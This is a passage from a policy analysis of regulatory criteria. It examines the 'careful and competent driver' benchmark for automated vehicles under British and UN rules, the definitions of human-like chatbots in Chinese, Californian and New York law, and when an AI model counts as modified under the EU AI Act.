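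The second option relies on fault, which is a poor proxy for safety, although it sounds like the strictest option. A car that brakes hard for plastic bags may cause many collisions in which the driver behind takes the blame. A single crash that was the car's fault would also breach the option if people read it literally, and no test before release could show that such a crash will never happen.

"Competent and careful" also had the advantage of being familiar. In British criminal law, driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. Courts can leave the phrase undefined because they apply it to one piece of driving that has already happened, but an official who authorises a self-driving car has to apply it in advance to all the driving the car will do.

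The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The transport secretary must pay particular attention to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

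The Act allows a higher standard, but the draft statement sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers. The department's three main reasons are that a stricter standard could delay vehicles that would save lives, that it would go beyond the international rules, and that nobody has defined it. The first is reasonable if the vehicles drive as well as careful people. The last is weak, because the department did not find a clear definition of "careful and competent" either.

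### Describing the driver by behaviour

Between June and September 2025, the government asked for evidence on the safety principles. It received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, including safety groups, insurers and vehicle developers. No disability group or academic body replied. According to the Department for Transport's summary (2026), some critics thought a human benchmark unambitious because the public expects much higher safety from trains and aircraft. Others saw no practical way to compare a machine with human drivers on the scale required.

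No clear definition of "careful and competent" driving emerged. The department also commissioned six public workshops in three places, where participants often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. Their support for the standard was moderate, and rose when they understood that it was higher than that of an average driver. They could easily describe how a careful and competent driver drives, mostly without mentioning crash statistics.

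The department therefore used behaviour as the basis for its principles. It grouped the descriptions from the responses and workshops into five themes:

| Theme | What the draft principles expect | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle control | Smooth, stable driving, even when something unexpected happens | How smooth |
| Hazards | Predicting danger and acting in good time | How early is early enough |
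| Traffic rules | Obeying the law and the Highway Code | What to do when two rules conflict |
| Other road users | Being considerate, especially to people most at risk | How much room to leave a cyclist |
| Conditions | Adapting to the road and weather, with safe margins | Which margins are safe |

The full draft has ten principles. Others cover the emergency services, for example, and the limits within which a vehicle can drive itself.

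The themes are useful because examiners already assess human drivers this way. The agency that runs British driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' framework for machines, initially for commercial pilot schemes. But the draft still contains "safe", "considerate" and "appropriate", so two examiners could watch the same overtaking manoeuvre and disagree. Agreed recordings of good and bad driving would help them more than adding similar terms to the draft.

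Inferring safety from good behaviour is harder. The department assumes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will together be as safe as those drivers. This assumption is more reasonable for people than for machines. An examiner who sees a learner stop for three pedestrians can expect the learner to stop for a fourth in a dinosaur costume, but a machine might stop for the first three and fail to recognise the fourth as a person. Machines therefore need tests in many unusual situations that an examiner would never include for a human.

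The tenth principle comes closest to a definition. If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, its data should represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This is much easier to apply than "careful and competent", because a researcher can exclude trips on which the driver was drunk or using a phone. But many otherwise careful drivers speed on empty roads, and the researcher would have to decide whether to exclude those drivers altogether or only the minutes when they were speeding.

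### A driver fit to train as an examiner

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a different benchmark for systems that keep a car in its lane. According to the Department for Transport, RDW defines a careful and competent driver as one with the driving skill needed to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, the organisation that runs Dutch driving tests. Participants in the British workshops similarly suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

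An authority can find people who meet this definition. If RDW and a manufacturer disagree about how much distance a careful driver keeps in heavy rain, they can ask several such people to drive the route and measure the distance they keep. Vehicle regulators don't have to decide who is good enough, because an existing institution already has.

However, people taking an entrance test know that somebody is watching, so the test measures their competence more than their care. A skilled driver may still text on the way home. The standard would also change whenever CBR changed its admission requirements, perhaps because it was short of examiners. RDW could avoid that by using the requirements as they stood on a fixed date, much as OpenAI used the tools of 2021 as its baseline for biology. Candidates also can't safely demonstrate what they would do in a crash at 100 km/h, so regulators need simulations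 or records of real events to assess emergencies.

### Counting crashes

A respondent and a workshop participant both suggested a numerical standard instead. Self-driving vehicles might have to crash a certain percentage less often than people do, or match the safest tenth of drivers. The second version would be hard to use because most drivers have no crash in a given year, so crash records can't be used to tell the safest tenth from drivers who were lucky.

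The department rejected a numerical target, mainly because early British fleets will be too small to provide the evidence. Great Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to cover about 600 million miles without a death to support a claim that its death rate is lower. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take 120 years. Minor collisions are far more common and would provide evidence sooner, but the department warns that its statistics may not capture all of them. Crash figures are also unavailable for vehicles still awaiting permission to drive.

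Larger fleets abroad already provide some evidence. Waymo's taxis in American cities had driven 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel by January 2025. The company's peer-reviewed research found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 92%, and those that injured cyclists by 82%. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

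The insurance results are especially useful because people who suffer damage have a financial reason to report it. But Waymo supplied its own mileage and claims data, and the results apply to one company on American roads. The comparison was also mostly with drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones. With the invented figures above, an 85% reduction from the average would leave 0.3 crashes per million miles, 70% below the careful drivers' rate of one. So Waymo's cars probably crash less often than careful drivers too, unless a small minority of bad drivers cause nearly all human crashes.

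Total injuries can also fall while injuries in one group rise. If serious injuries among car occupants fell from 80 to 30 a year while those among cyclists rose from 20 to 40, the total would fall by 30%. Under the sixth draft principle, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

Crash rates are therefore more useful after authorisation than before it. The Act requires the transport secretary to monitor the vehicles and publish an annual report, which could show that cars with good test results perform badly on the road.

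### After the consultation closed

The consultation closed in September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published its response or a final statement by early December. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, the transport technology industry's association, supported the draft as a sensible foundation.

In October the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) addressed a wider set of criteria for allowing driverless passenger services, including congestion, accessibility, passengers' personal safety and the jobs of taxi drivers. A car could drive perfectly and still do badly on most of these. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport journalist Wolmar (2026) welcomed the assembly's call for more local control over decisions that central government now makes.

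Wolmar also describes overtaking one of London's couple of dozen test cars, which still have safety drivers. It had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a parking car blocked its way. Stopping was careful but hardly competent. A criterion that combines two qualities should let an assessor fail a vehicle that lacks either.

### The United Nations rules

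On 24 June 2026, a week after the British consultation opened, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members include countries outside Europe. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists China, Japan, the United States, the EU and the UK among the supporters.

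The rules come in two sets because the countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is its counterpart under a 1998 one. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of January 2027, later than UN News expected. UN News had said the rules would take effect in about a month.

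Regulation 185 requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept". Under draft guidance summarised in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, manufacturers should explain how they define and apply this comparison, taking account of national differences. They can use a simulated reference driver, a set of behaviours or both, and the guidance does not presume that any of these options is better.

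That flexibility is understandable for rules that have to cover both a motorway lorry and a city taxi. But it lets two manufacturers choose different careful drivers as their benchmark, much as the two makers of fall detectors chose different reference cases. An approval authority examines a vehicle manufacturer's choice, however, whereas many AI providers assess themselves.

### A careful driver in numbers

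An older UN rule, Regulation 157, gives an example of a simulated reference driver. Adopted in 2021, it covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, now at speeds of up to 130 km/h. An annex deals with three emergencies: another car cuts in, the car in front changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the car in front brakes suddenly.

In the annex, UNECE divides these emergencies into preventable and unpreventable ones, according to whether a simulated competent and careful driver could avoid a crash. Mattas and colleagues' *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) explains that an automated system has to avoid the preventable crashes but only has to make the others less severe. The simulated driver's reaction time therefore helps determine which crashes the system has to avoid.

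The annex offers two models of this driver. When another car cuts in, the first model works as follows:

1. **Noticing.** Cars wander a little within their lanes, so the driver ignores the other car until it is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
2. **Perceiving the risk.** This takes 0.4 seconds.
3. **Starting to brake.** This takes another 0.75 seconds.
4. **Braking.** The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and then stays there.

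The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds, and never steers away.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and a car doing a steady 20 m/s moves into its lane. The closing speed is 10 m/s. The gap between them shrinks until the automated car has slowed to the other car's speed:

| Stage | Calculation | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk and starting to brake | 10 × (0.4 + 0.75) | 11.5 m |
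| Braking builds up | 10 × 0.6 − (7.6 × 0.6²) ÷ 6 | 5.5 m |
| Full braking | 7.72² ÷ (2 × 7.6) | 3.9 m |
| Total | | about 21 m |

The 7.72 in the third row is the closing speed once the brakes are fully on (10 − 7.6 × 0.6 ÷ 2). The crash is preventable if the gap is about 21 m or more when the driver begins to perceive the cut-in.

If the driver needs another 0.35 seconds to react, the cars come 3.5 m closer before braking starts (10 × 0.35), and the shortest gap at which the driver can avoid a crash rises to about 24.5 m. A crash that began with a gap of 23 m would count against the automated car under the original figures, but not under the new ones, because the slower driver could not have prevented it. A committee could relax the test by changing only the reaction time, without changing the phrase "competent and careful".

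The regulation also contains a binding rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid a crash if, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking, the time left before a collision is more than the closing speed in m/s divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

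The binding rule measures the gap later than the model does, so 11.8 m and 21 m are not directly comparable. If the other car took 0.72 seconds to reach the point where the rule measures the gap, the starting gap would have been 19 m, and the rule would be slightly stricter than the model. If it took 1.5 seconds, the starting gap would have been about 27 m, and the model would be stricter.

The second model predicts from the movement of both cars whether their paths will cross, so it can react before the other car has left the middle of its lane. It brakes gently if a risk is developing and harder if a crash is close.

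### Three crashes that people had avoided

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) was the first published test of either model against real emergencies. The researchers took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each near-crash, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time.

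The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars from video and radar. They then replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's, keeping the car at a constant speed until the model braked. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Timing compared with the volunteer | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
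| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed in three events in which ordinary volunteers had avoided a collision. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. Most of the volunteers braked while that car was still entirely in its own lane, but the model begins to react only after the car leaves the middle of its lane, and its reaction time is the same however urgent the situation is. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a half-second delay shortens the gap by 5 m.

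The second model may be too cautious. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the volunteer, and in one it reacted to a car still two lanes away. Mattas and colleagues had already found that in ordinary motorway traffic it sometimes braked for cars that never left their lanes. A system that drove like this could annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

The first model is too lenient, and the second can be too strict. Under the first, an automated car would be excused for some crashes that a person could have prevented. Under the second, it might be blamed for a crash that no person could have prevented, because the modelled driver had already slowed down in response to a slight drift that a careful driver would reasonably ignore.

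Olleja and colleagues conclude that an automated system should never crash where a competent and careful driver would not, and should generally brake neither earlier nor later than that driver. The first part follows from the rule's purpose, but the second is more doubtful, because the regulation sets a minimum and UNECE expects machines to prevent some crashes that people cannot. If a car's sensors detect a real cut-in sooner than a person would, it should brake sooner. Braking when nobody is cutting in is the fault to look for, and testers can measure it separately.

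Three crashes out of 24 is 13%, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The researchers looked only at cut-ins on fairly straight American roads, and left out events in which the volunteer steered away or was distracted. They also ignored other traffic, which may have caused some of the braking.

The models were compared only with people who had avoided a crash, but this selection probably matters little, because only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and the researchers suspect that the group drove no better than average. If so, a careful driver would have reacted even sooner, and the first model is further from its description than the results suggest.

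### How much weight the models carry

Regulators would probably reply that the models were never meant to decide an approval alone. UNECE calls them guidance, and the binding rule for cut-ins does not depend on them. A manufacturer must also meet many other requirements, so a car could not get approval just by outperforming a slow simulated driver.

The 2026 rules rely even less on a single simulated driver. Presenting them to the forum in March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said they depend more on how manufacturers manage safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles once they are on the road. It must also produce a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

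This is a good answer to the claim that a flawed model alone will put dangerous cars on the road. Monitoring can also catch problems that the model misses. The European Commission has tested warning signs that can be measured without waiting for a crash, such as how closely a car follows the one in front. On data from the same American study, this measure ranked a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). But humans were driving in those crashes, and an automated car may fail in ways that following distance does not reveal.

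The answer is less convincing as a defence of the criterion. If the models matter little, something else has to determine what "competent and careful" means, and under Regulation 185 the manufacturer is the first to propose it. A safety case built around a reference driver who reacts half a second too late could be thorough and well documented but still wrong about which crashes a person would avoid. An authority can notice this error only if it checks the reference driver against real emergencies, as Olleja and colleagues did.

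The assessment rules also have gaps. In a September 2026 paper, the UK identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A working group will consider such problems in the next phase. The guidance on the competent and careful driver is not final either. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for the guidance's possible adoption, at least about six weeks after the regulation is due to take effect. Until then, authorities could at least publish the reference driver used for each approval, including its reaction time, so that others can work out which crashes that benchmark allows.

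## Using "human-like" and "natural" to describe how an AI system speaks and behaves

Lawmakers have used a human driver as the minimum standard for self-driving cars, but in chatbot laws they use "human-like" to define which systems a rule covers. A company whose product counts as human-like takes on extra duties, so it has a reason to argue that the product doesn't meet the definition. China, California and New York have all written such definitions since 2025, mainly because lawmakers there worry that users, especially children, will become emotionally dependent on chatbots or come to harm after confiding in them.

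### China's measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments adopted the *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (roughly, "interim measures on human-like AI interaction services") on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to services for the public in China that both simulate a person's personality traits, thinking patterns and communication style, and provide continuous emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support.

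The first condition excludes very little, because any fluent chatbot imitates the way people communicate. Most of the argument will therefore be about the second condition.

In the English version of the December 2025 draft in CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, a simulated personality "enabling emotional interaction with humans" was enough to meet the definition. The draft did not contain the word "continuous", so a bank's chatbot that apologised to an angry customer might have qualified. Two lawyers, 贾 and 龙 (2026), pointed out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the whole definition depended on "emotional interaction" and that the phrase might need clarifying.

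The final text adds "continuous" and the examples of care, companionship and support. It also excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as they involve no continuous emotional interaction. This exclusion does not narrow the definition, since a service without such interaction would not have met it anyway. It reassures the makers of ordinary tools, but a homework tutor that becomes a child's confidant is not exempt merely because it is an educational service.

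The measures don't specify how much interaction counts as "continuous", which could mean one conversation that lasts all evening or ten minutes a day for a month. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, think the final definition still needs improvement and recommend combining a general clause with a list. The text already has a little of both, so a longer list would help mainly with the products it names.

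A provider whose service is covered has to do the following, among other things:

- tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and remind them again with a pop-up or similar notice if they show signs of dependence
- remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to keep them talking
- refuse to offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and get a guardian's consent before offering other human-like services to children under 14
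- step in when a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact
- assess the service's safety before launch, and again when it has a million registered users or 100,000 active ones a month.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports a maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. Authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would deter a large company far more.

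### The wording in California and New York

The word "human-like" applies to different things in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), part of a law on "AI companions".

| | California, SB 243 | New York, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is human-like | The chatbot's "responses" | The "relationship" with the user |
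| Main test | The system is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | The system is "designed to simulate" a sustained relationship |
| Features named | Anthropomorphic features, and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions | Memory of earlier sessions, unprompted questions about emotions, and ongoing dialogue on personal matters |
| Exempt | Bots used only for customer service, productivity, internal research or technical help; some game characters; some voice-activated speakers | Systems used solely for customer service or inside a business; systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help |

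New York's definition joins its three features with "and", so a system must have all three to meet it. California's definition has no equivalent of the feature about unprompted questions, so Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as slightly broader.

New York has since passed a second law, which protects minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) drops "human-like" from the main definition. It covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". ("Natural language" here has its undisputed meaning of ordinary language such as English.) Seeming human is instead one of the forbidden features. An operator may not give minors a chatbot whose replies suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions.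 The operator must treat every user as a minor unless it has checked the user's age by an approved method.

Moving the word in this way makes part of the law easier to apply. A tester can search transcripts for a chatbot that claims to feel lonely, but not for a "human-like relationship". But the list of forbidden features also includes "flattery or sycophancy", which people will dispute just as much. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which might be encouragement or flattery.

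### Four products

Suppose a lawyer has to classify four products, all built on language models:

- a phone company's **customer-service bot**, which answers questions about bills
- a **general assistant**, which drafts emails, explains homework, remembers earlier chats and replies kindly to people who say they are lonely
- a **companion app**, with a named character who remembers the user's life and asks each evening how they are feeling
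- a **game character**, an innkeeper in a fantasy game who remembers the player's quests and consoles them after a defeat, but can't talk about anything outside the game.

| Product | China | California | New York, 2025 | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service bot | No | No | No | Not if it is unable to discuss anything else |
| General assistant | Depends on how people use it | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
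| Companion app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Game character | Possibly | No | Probably not | Yes |

The definitions differ most clearly on the general assistant. It meets California's test because it is *capable* of meeting social needs, and people use it for far more than the purposes California exempts. It probably falls outside New York's 2025 law because its developer did not *design* it to simulate a relationship and it doesn't ask unprompted questions about feelings. In China, coverage depends on whether the service *provides* continuous emotional interaction, which may vary by user.

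Lawyers disagree about how broad California's definition is. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, consider it broad enough to be a risk for assistants with seemingly innocuous purposes. Morrison Foerster, in *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, reads both states' laws as aimed at simulated companionship "rather than ordinary task-based chatbots". That reading works for an assistant inside a spreadsheet program, but it is less convincing for one that will discuss a user's divorce and ask about it the next day, because the California statute's wording fits such an assistant quite well.

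California's law exempts the innkeeper because he is a character in a game. If the developer lets him talk about the player's real life, he loses the exemption and the law probably covers him. New York's 2025 law has no exemption for games, but an innkeeper who never discusses "matters personal to the user" lacks one of the three features required for the law to apply. China has no exemption for games either, and consoling a player for months could well count as continuous emotional support.

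New York's 2026 law would cover a video game innkeeper played by an AI system. The features it forbids include suggesting that the system is a "real or fictional individual or character that is human". An innkeeper who mentions his late wife would break this rule with any player whose age the operator has not checked, with a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Lawmakers were presumably thinking of chatbots that pose as a child's friend. A game exemption like California's would have avoided the problem.

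The companion app falls under every definition, but its developer could take it outside New York's 2025 definition by removing the evening question about feelings. The character would still remember everything and talk about the user's life. A definition that requires several features at once is easy to check, but developers can easily avoid it by removing one of them.

### Design, capability or use

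Each approach needs different evidence. Evidence of *design intent* comes from internal documents and advertising, and the developer chooses what goes into both. A tester can establish *capability* before launch by talking to the system, but a capability test will cover more products every year, because almost any good language model can now hold a warm conversation and remember it. *Actual use* is closest to the harm, but it can be observed only after launch, and measuring it means reading or classifying private conversations.

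Suppose a general assistant has 5 million users a month in China, and 3% of them talk to it about their loneliness most days. The developer didn't design it as a companion, but 150,000 people use it as one, more than the 100,000 monthly users at which a companion service has to repeat its safety assessment. The Chinese measures don't specify whether, with 3% of users doing this, they apply to the whole service, only to those conversations, or to neither.

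A drafter could combine the approaches by covering products designed or advertised as companions from the first day, and other products once a stated share of users treat them as companions. New York's 2026 law avoids the difficulty by covering nearly everything, but that has its own drawback. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version would include tools such as tutoring tools and coding assistants, and that none of its examples "pose the companion-chatbot harms". The exemptions in the final text help only if the tool cannot respond on other topics, which is hard to guarantee for anything built on a general model.

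Broad coverage can also make a product less safe. The 2026 law restricts the use of health information that a minor gave in an earlier session. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier mention of the allergy to warn the child.

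California kept the definition from SB 243 in 2026 but will require operators that admit children to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). A single bad reply is therefore less likely to break the law there than in New York, whose 2026 law covers a forbidden feature "at any point" in a conversation.

### How natural a voice sounds

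None of these definitions includes a test of how human a system seems. Engineers who build synthetic voices have long had a test of how "natural" a voice sounds. Listeners hear short recordings one at a time and rate each from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average is the *mean opinion score*. In 2018, Shen and colleagues at Google reported in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* that their synthetic voice scored 4.53, while recordings of a professional speaker scored 4.58.

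A criterion that counts a voice as human-like if it scores at least 4.5 would be unreliable. Google's voice would have passed by only 0.03, and a different test of the same voice could easily have moved the score by more than that.

In *Stuck in the MOS pit* (2023), Kirkland and colleagues played the same recordings in several listening tests. They changed what listeners rated and whether the scale had half points, and both changes affected the scores of some voices. They also surveyed published papers and found that recordings of real people scored higher on average when researchers asked about "quality" than when they asked about "naturalness". Most of the papers did not report the instructions given to listeners.

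**Comparison samples.** Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, however good or bad the voices are. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) studied this in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* by repeating a listening test, each time with fewer of the worse voices. The same recordings can get an excellent score when compared with robotic voices and a mediocre one when compared with equally good voices. A company could therefore raise its score by including much worse voices in the test.

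In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS More Rigorously*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) tested three well-known text-to-speech systems while varying factors such as how they recruited and instructed listeners. They obtained at least three of the six possible rankings, so the set-up strongly influenced which voice came out best.

A fixed score is therefore a poor threshold unless the criterion also fixes the instructions, the scale, the other recordings and the kind of listener. The criterion can also require recordings of real people reading the same sentences and limit the gap between the two scores, which was 0.05 in Google's test. This reduces the effect of a generous or strict panel, because the same listeners rate both. The result still only covers short clips, and a voice that reads one sentence perfectly can sound strange over ten minutes, for example if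 it reads bad news in a constantly cheerful tone.

### Blind conversations

Researchers can test whether an AI system's conversation is human-like by asking people to tell the system from a person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people, some of them students and the rest from an online platform for paid studies. Each judge exchanged text messages for five minutes with two partners at once, another participant and an AI system, and then decided which was the human. A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time.

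| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real human almost three times out of four when it had these instructions, but less than half the time when it didn't. The test therefore measured the model together with its instructions, so a regulator should test the finished product. This matters for companion apps, which are sold with a persona, and for most assistants, which are set up to say they are an AI.

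Jones and Bergen's set-up also differs from the situation SB 243 covers. The California law requires an operator to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a "reasonable person" would be misled into thinking it human. Jones and Bergen's judges knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to identify it. Somebody who gets a friendly message from an unlabelled account has no such warning, so a chatbot that judges usually identify might still mislead many ordinary users. In a closer test, people would chat with either a person or the chatbot for some everyday purpose, and only afterwards be asked whom they thought they were talking to.

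Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4.5. They are unlikely to fail five minutes of small talk for lack of ability, so their results would probably depend mostly on their instructions. Software trained to detect AI writing is harder to fool. Later in 2025, *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, by Pagan and colleagues, compared people's replies to social media posts with replies from nine openly available models. Such software could tell them apart 70% to 80% of the time, often by their emotional tone.

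### Whose reaction counts

These results support the objection that rules should not use "human-like" at all, because the term describes an observer's judgment rather than a property of the system. A person may judge a text to be human-like when a piece of software does not. ELIZA mostly turned users' statements back into questions, yet nearly a quarter of judges in 2025 took it for the human. A developer cannot tell how human-like its product is by inspecting it, and the answer may change as the public gets used to chatbots.

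Relying on people's reactions would be a serious defect in a rule about what a system can do. Seeming to drive like a person is not a good reason to license a self-driving car. But the chatbot laws are about effects on users. If the harm is that people are deceived or become attached, their reactions are part of what the law is meant to control, so it is reasonable to measure them. Courts already do something similar when they ask whether a food label would mislead a reasonable consumer.

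The drafter then has to choose whose impression counts. California uses a "reasonable person". New York's 2026 law forbids features that are deceptive to minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". If 5% of 13-year-olds came away from a chatbot believing that it was alive, and almost no adults did, the chatbot would probably pass in California and fail in New York. New York's choice suits a law for children, who can't be expected to protect themselves, but it leaves a developer unsure how credulous a child to plan for. A limit on the share of a specified age group that may be deceived would be easier to test.

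Testing whether users mistake a chatbot for a person also misses part of the harm. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Most users of a companion app likewise know that they are talking to software, so such a test would find no problem, and they would learn nothing from a notice that the chatbot is artificial. A regulator worried about dependence would learn more by finding out how many users have stopped seeing their friends, or have tried to give up the app and failed.

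## Deciding when a model or a piece of content counts as unmodified

A test of a chatbot's effect on its users applies to the version tested. If someone then changes the model, the results may no longer hold, so many rules depend on whether a system is still "unmodified". Because the word implies a comparison, a criterion that uses it needs a baseline, a way to measure change, and usually a list of changes that do not count as modifications.

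The strictest criterion counts a model as unmodified only if its file is identical to the original. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single number in the file almost always produces a different code. If a developer publishes the code for the model it tested, anyone who downloads the model can check that they have the same file. But rounding the model's numbers to save memory changes the code just as completely as retraining the model from scratch, so a hash can't show whether a change matters.

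### Substantial modification

For high-risk systems such as recruitment software, the EU AI Act uses the provider's first conformity assessment as the baseline. A *substantial modification* is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The changed system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

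Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together these are probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

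- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts the results for some demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

The third change involves no new code or data, yet it could alter who gets an interview more than the retraining does. The definition also depends on the vague word "affects", which, read literally, covers an update that makes the tool more accurate. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, has a more practical test, roughly whether the change creates a new hazard or raises the risk above the level in the original risk assessment.

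Providers will have a strong reason to call their changes minor. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, but a system already in service by then is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. A provider could stay outside the rules by presenting a redesign as a series of small updates, or by leaving a flawed tool as it is. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation in June 2026. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not qualify, as the EU's guidance on medical software already does.

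### A third of the original training

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose and no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. The European Commission instead looks at *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train the model. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who changes another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. Its *General FAQ* gives the same figure and states that the guidelines are not legally binding.

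Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which puts the threshold at 10²⁴. A company then *fine-tunes* the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) with 10²² calculations. This is a hundredth of the threshold, so the company does not become a provider of the model.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the company modifying a model can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

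| Original model | Threshold if the company knows the compute | Threshold if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, no systemic risk | 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, systemic risk | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The company's fine-tuning is below both thresholds for the first model. With 10²³ calculations, it would have become a provider only if it did not know the original figure. A company's knowledge is an odd basis for deciding whether a model has changed, but this rule gives companies a reason to ask for the figure or estimate it seriously.

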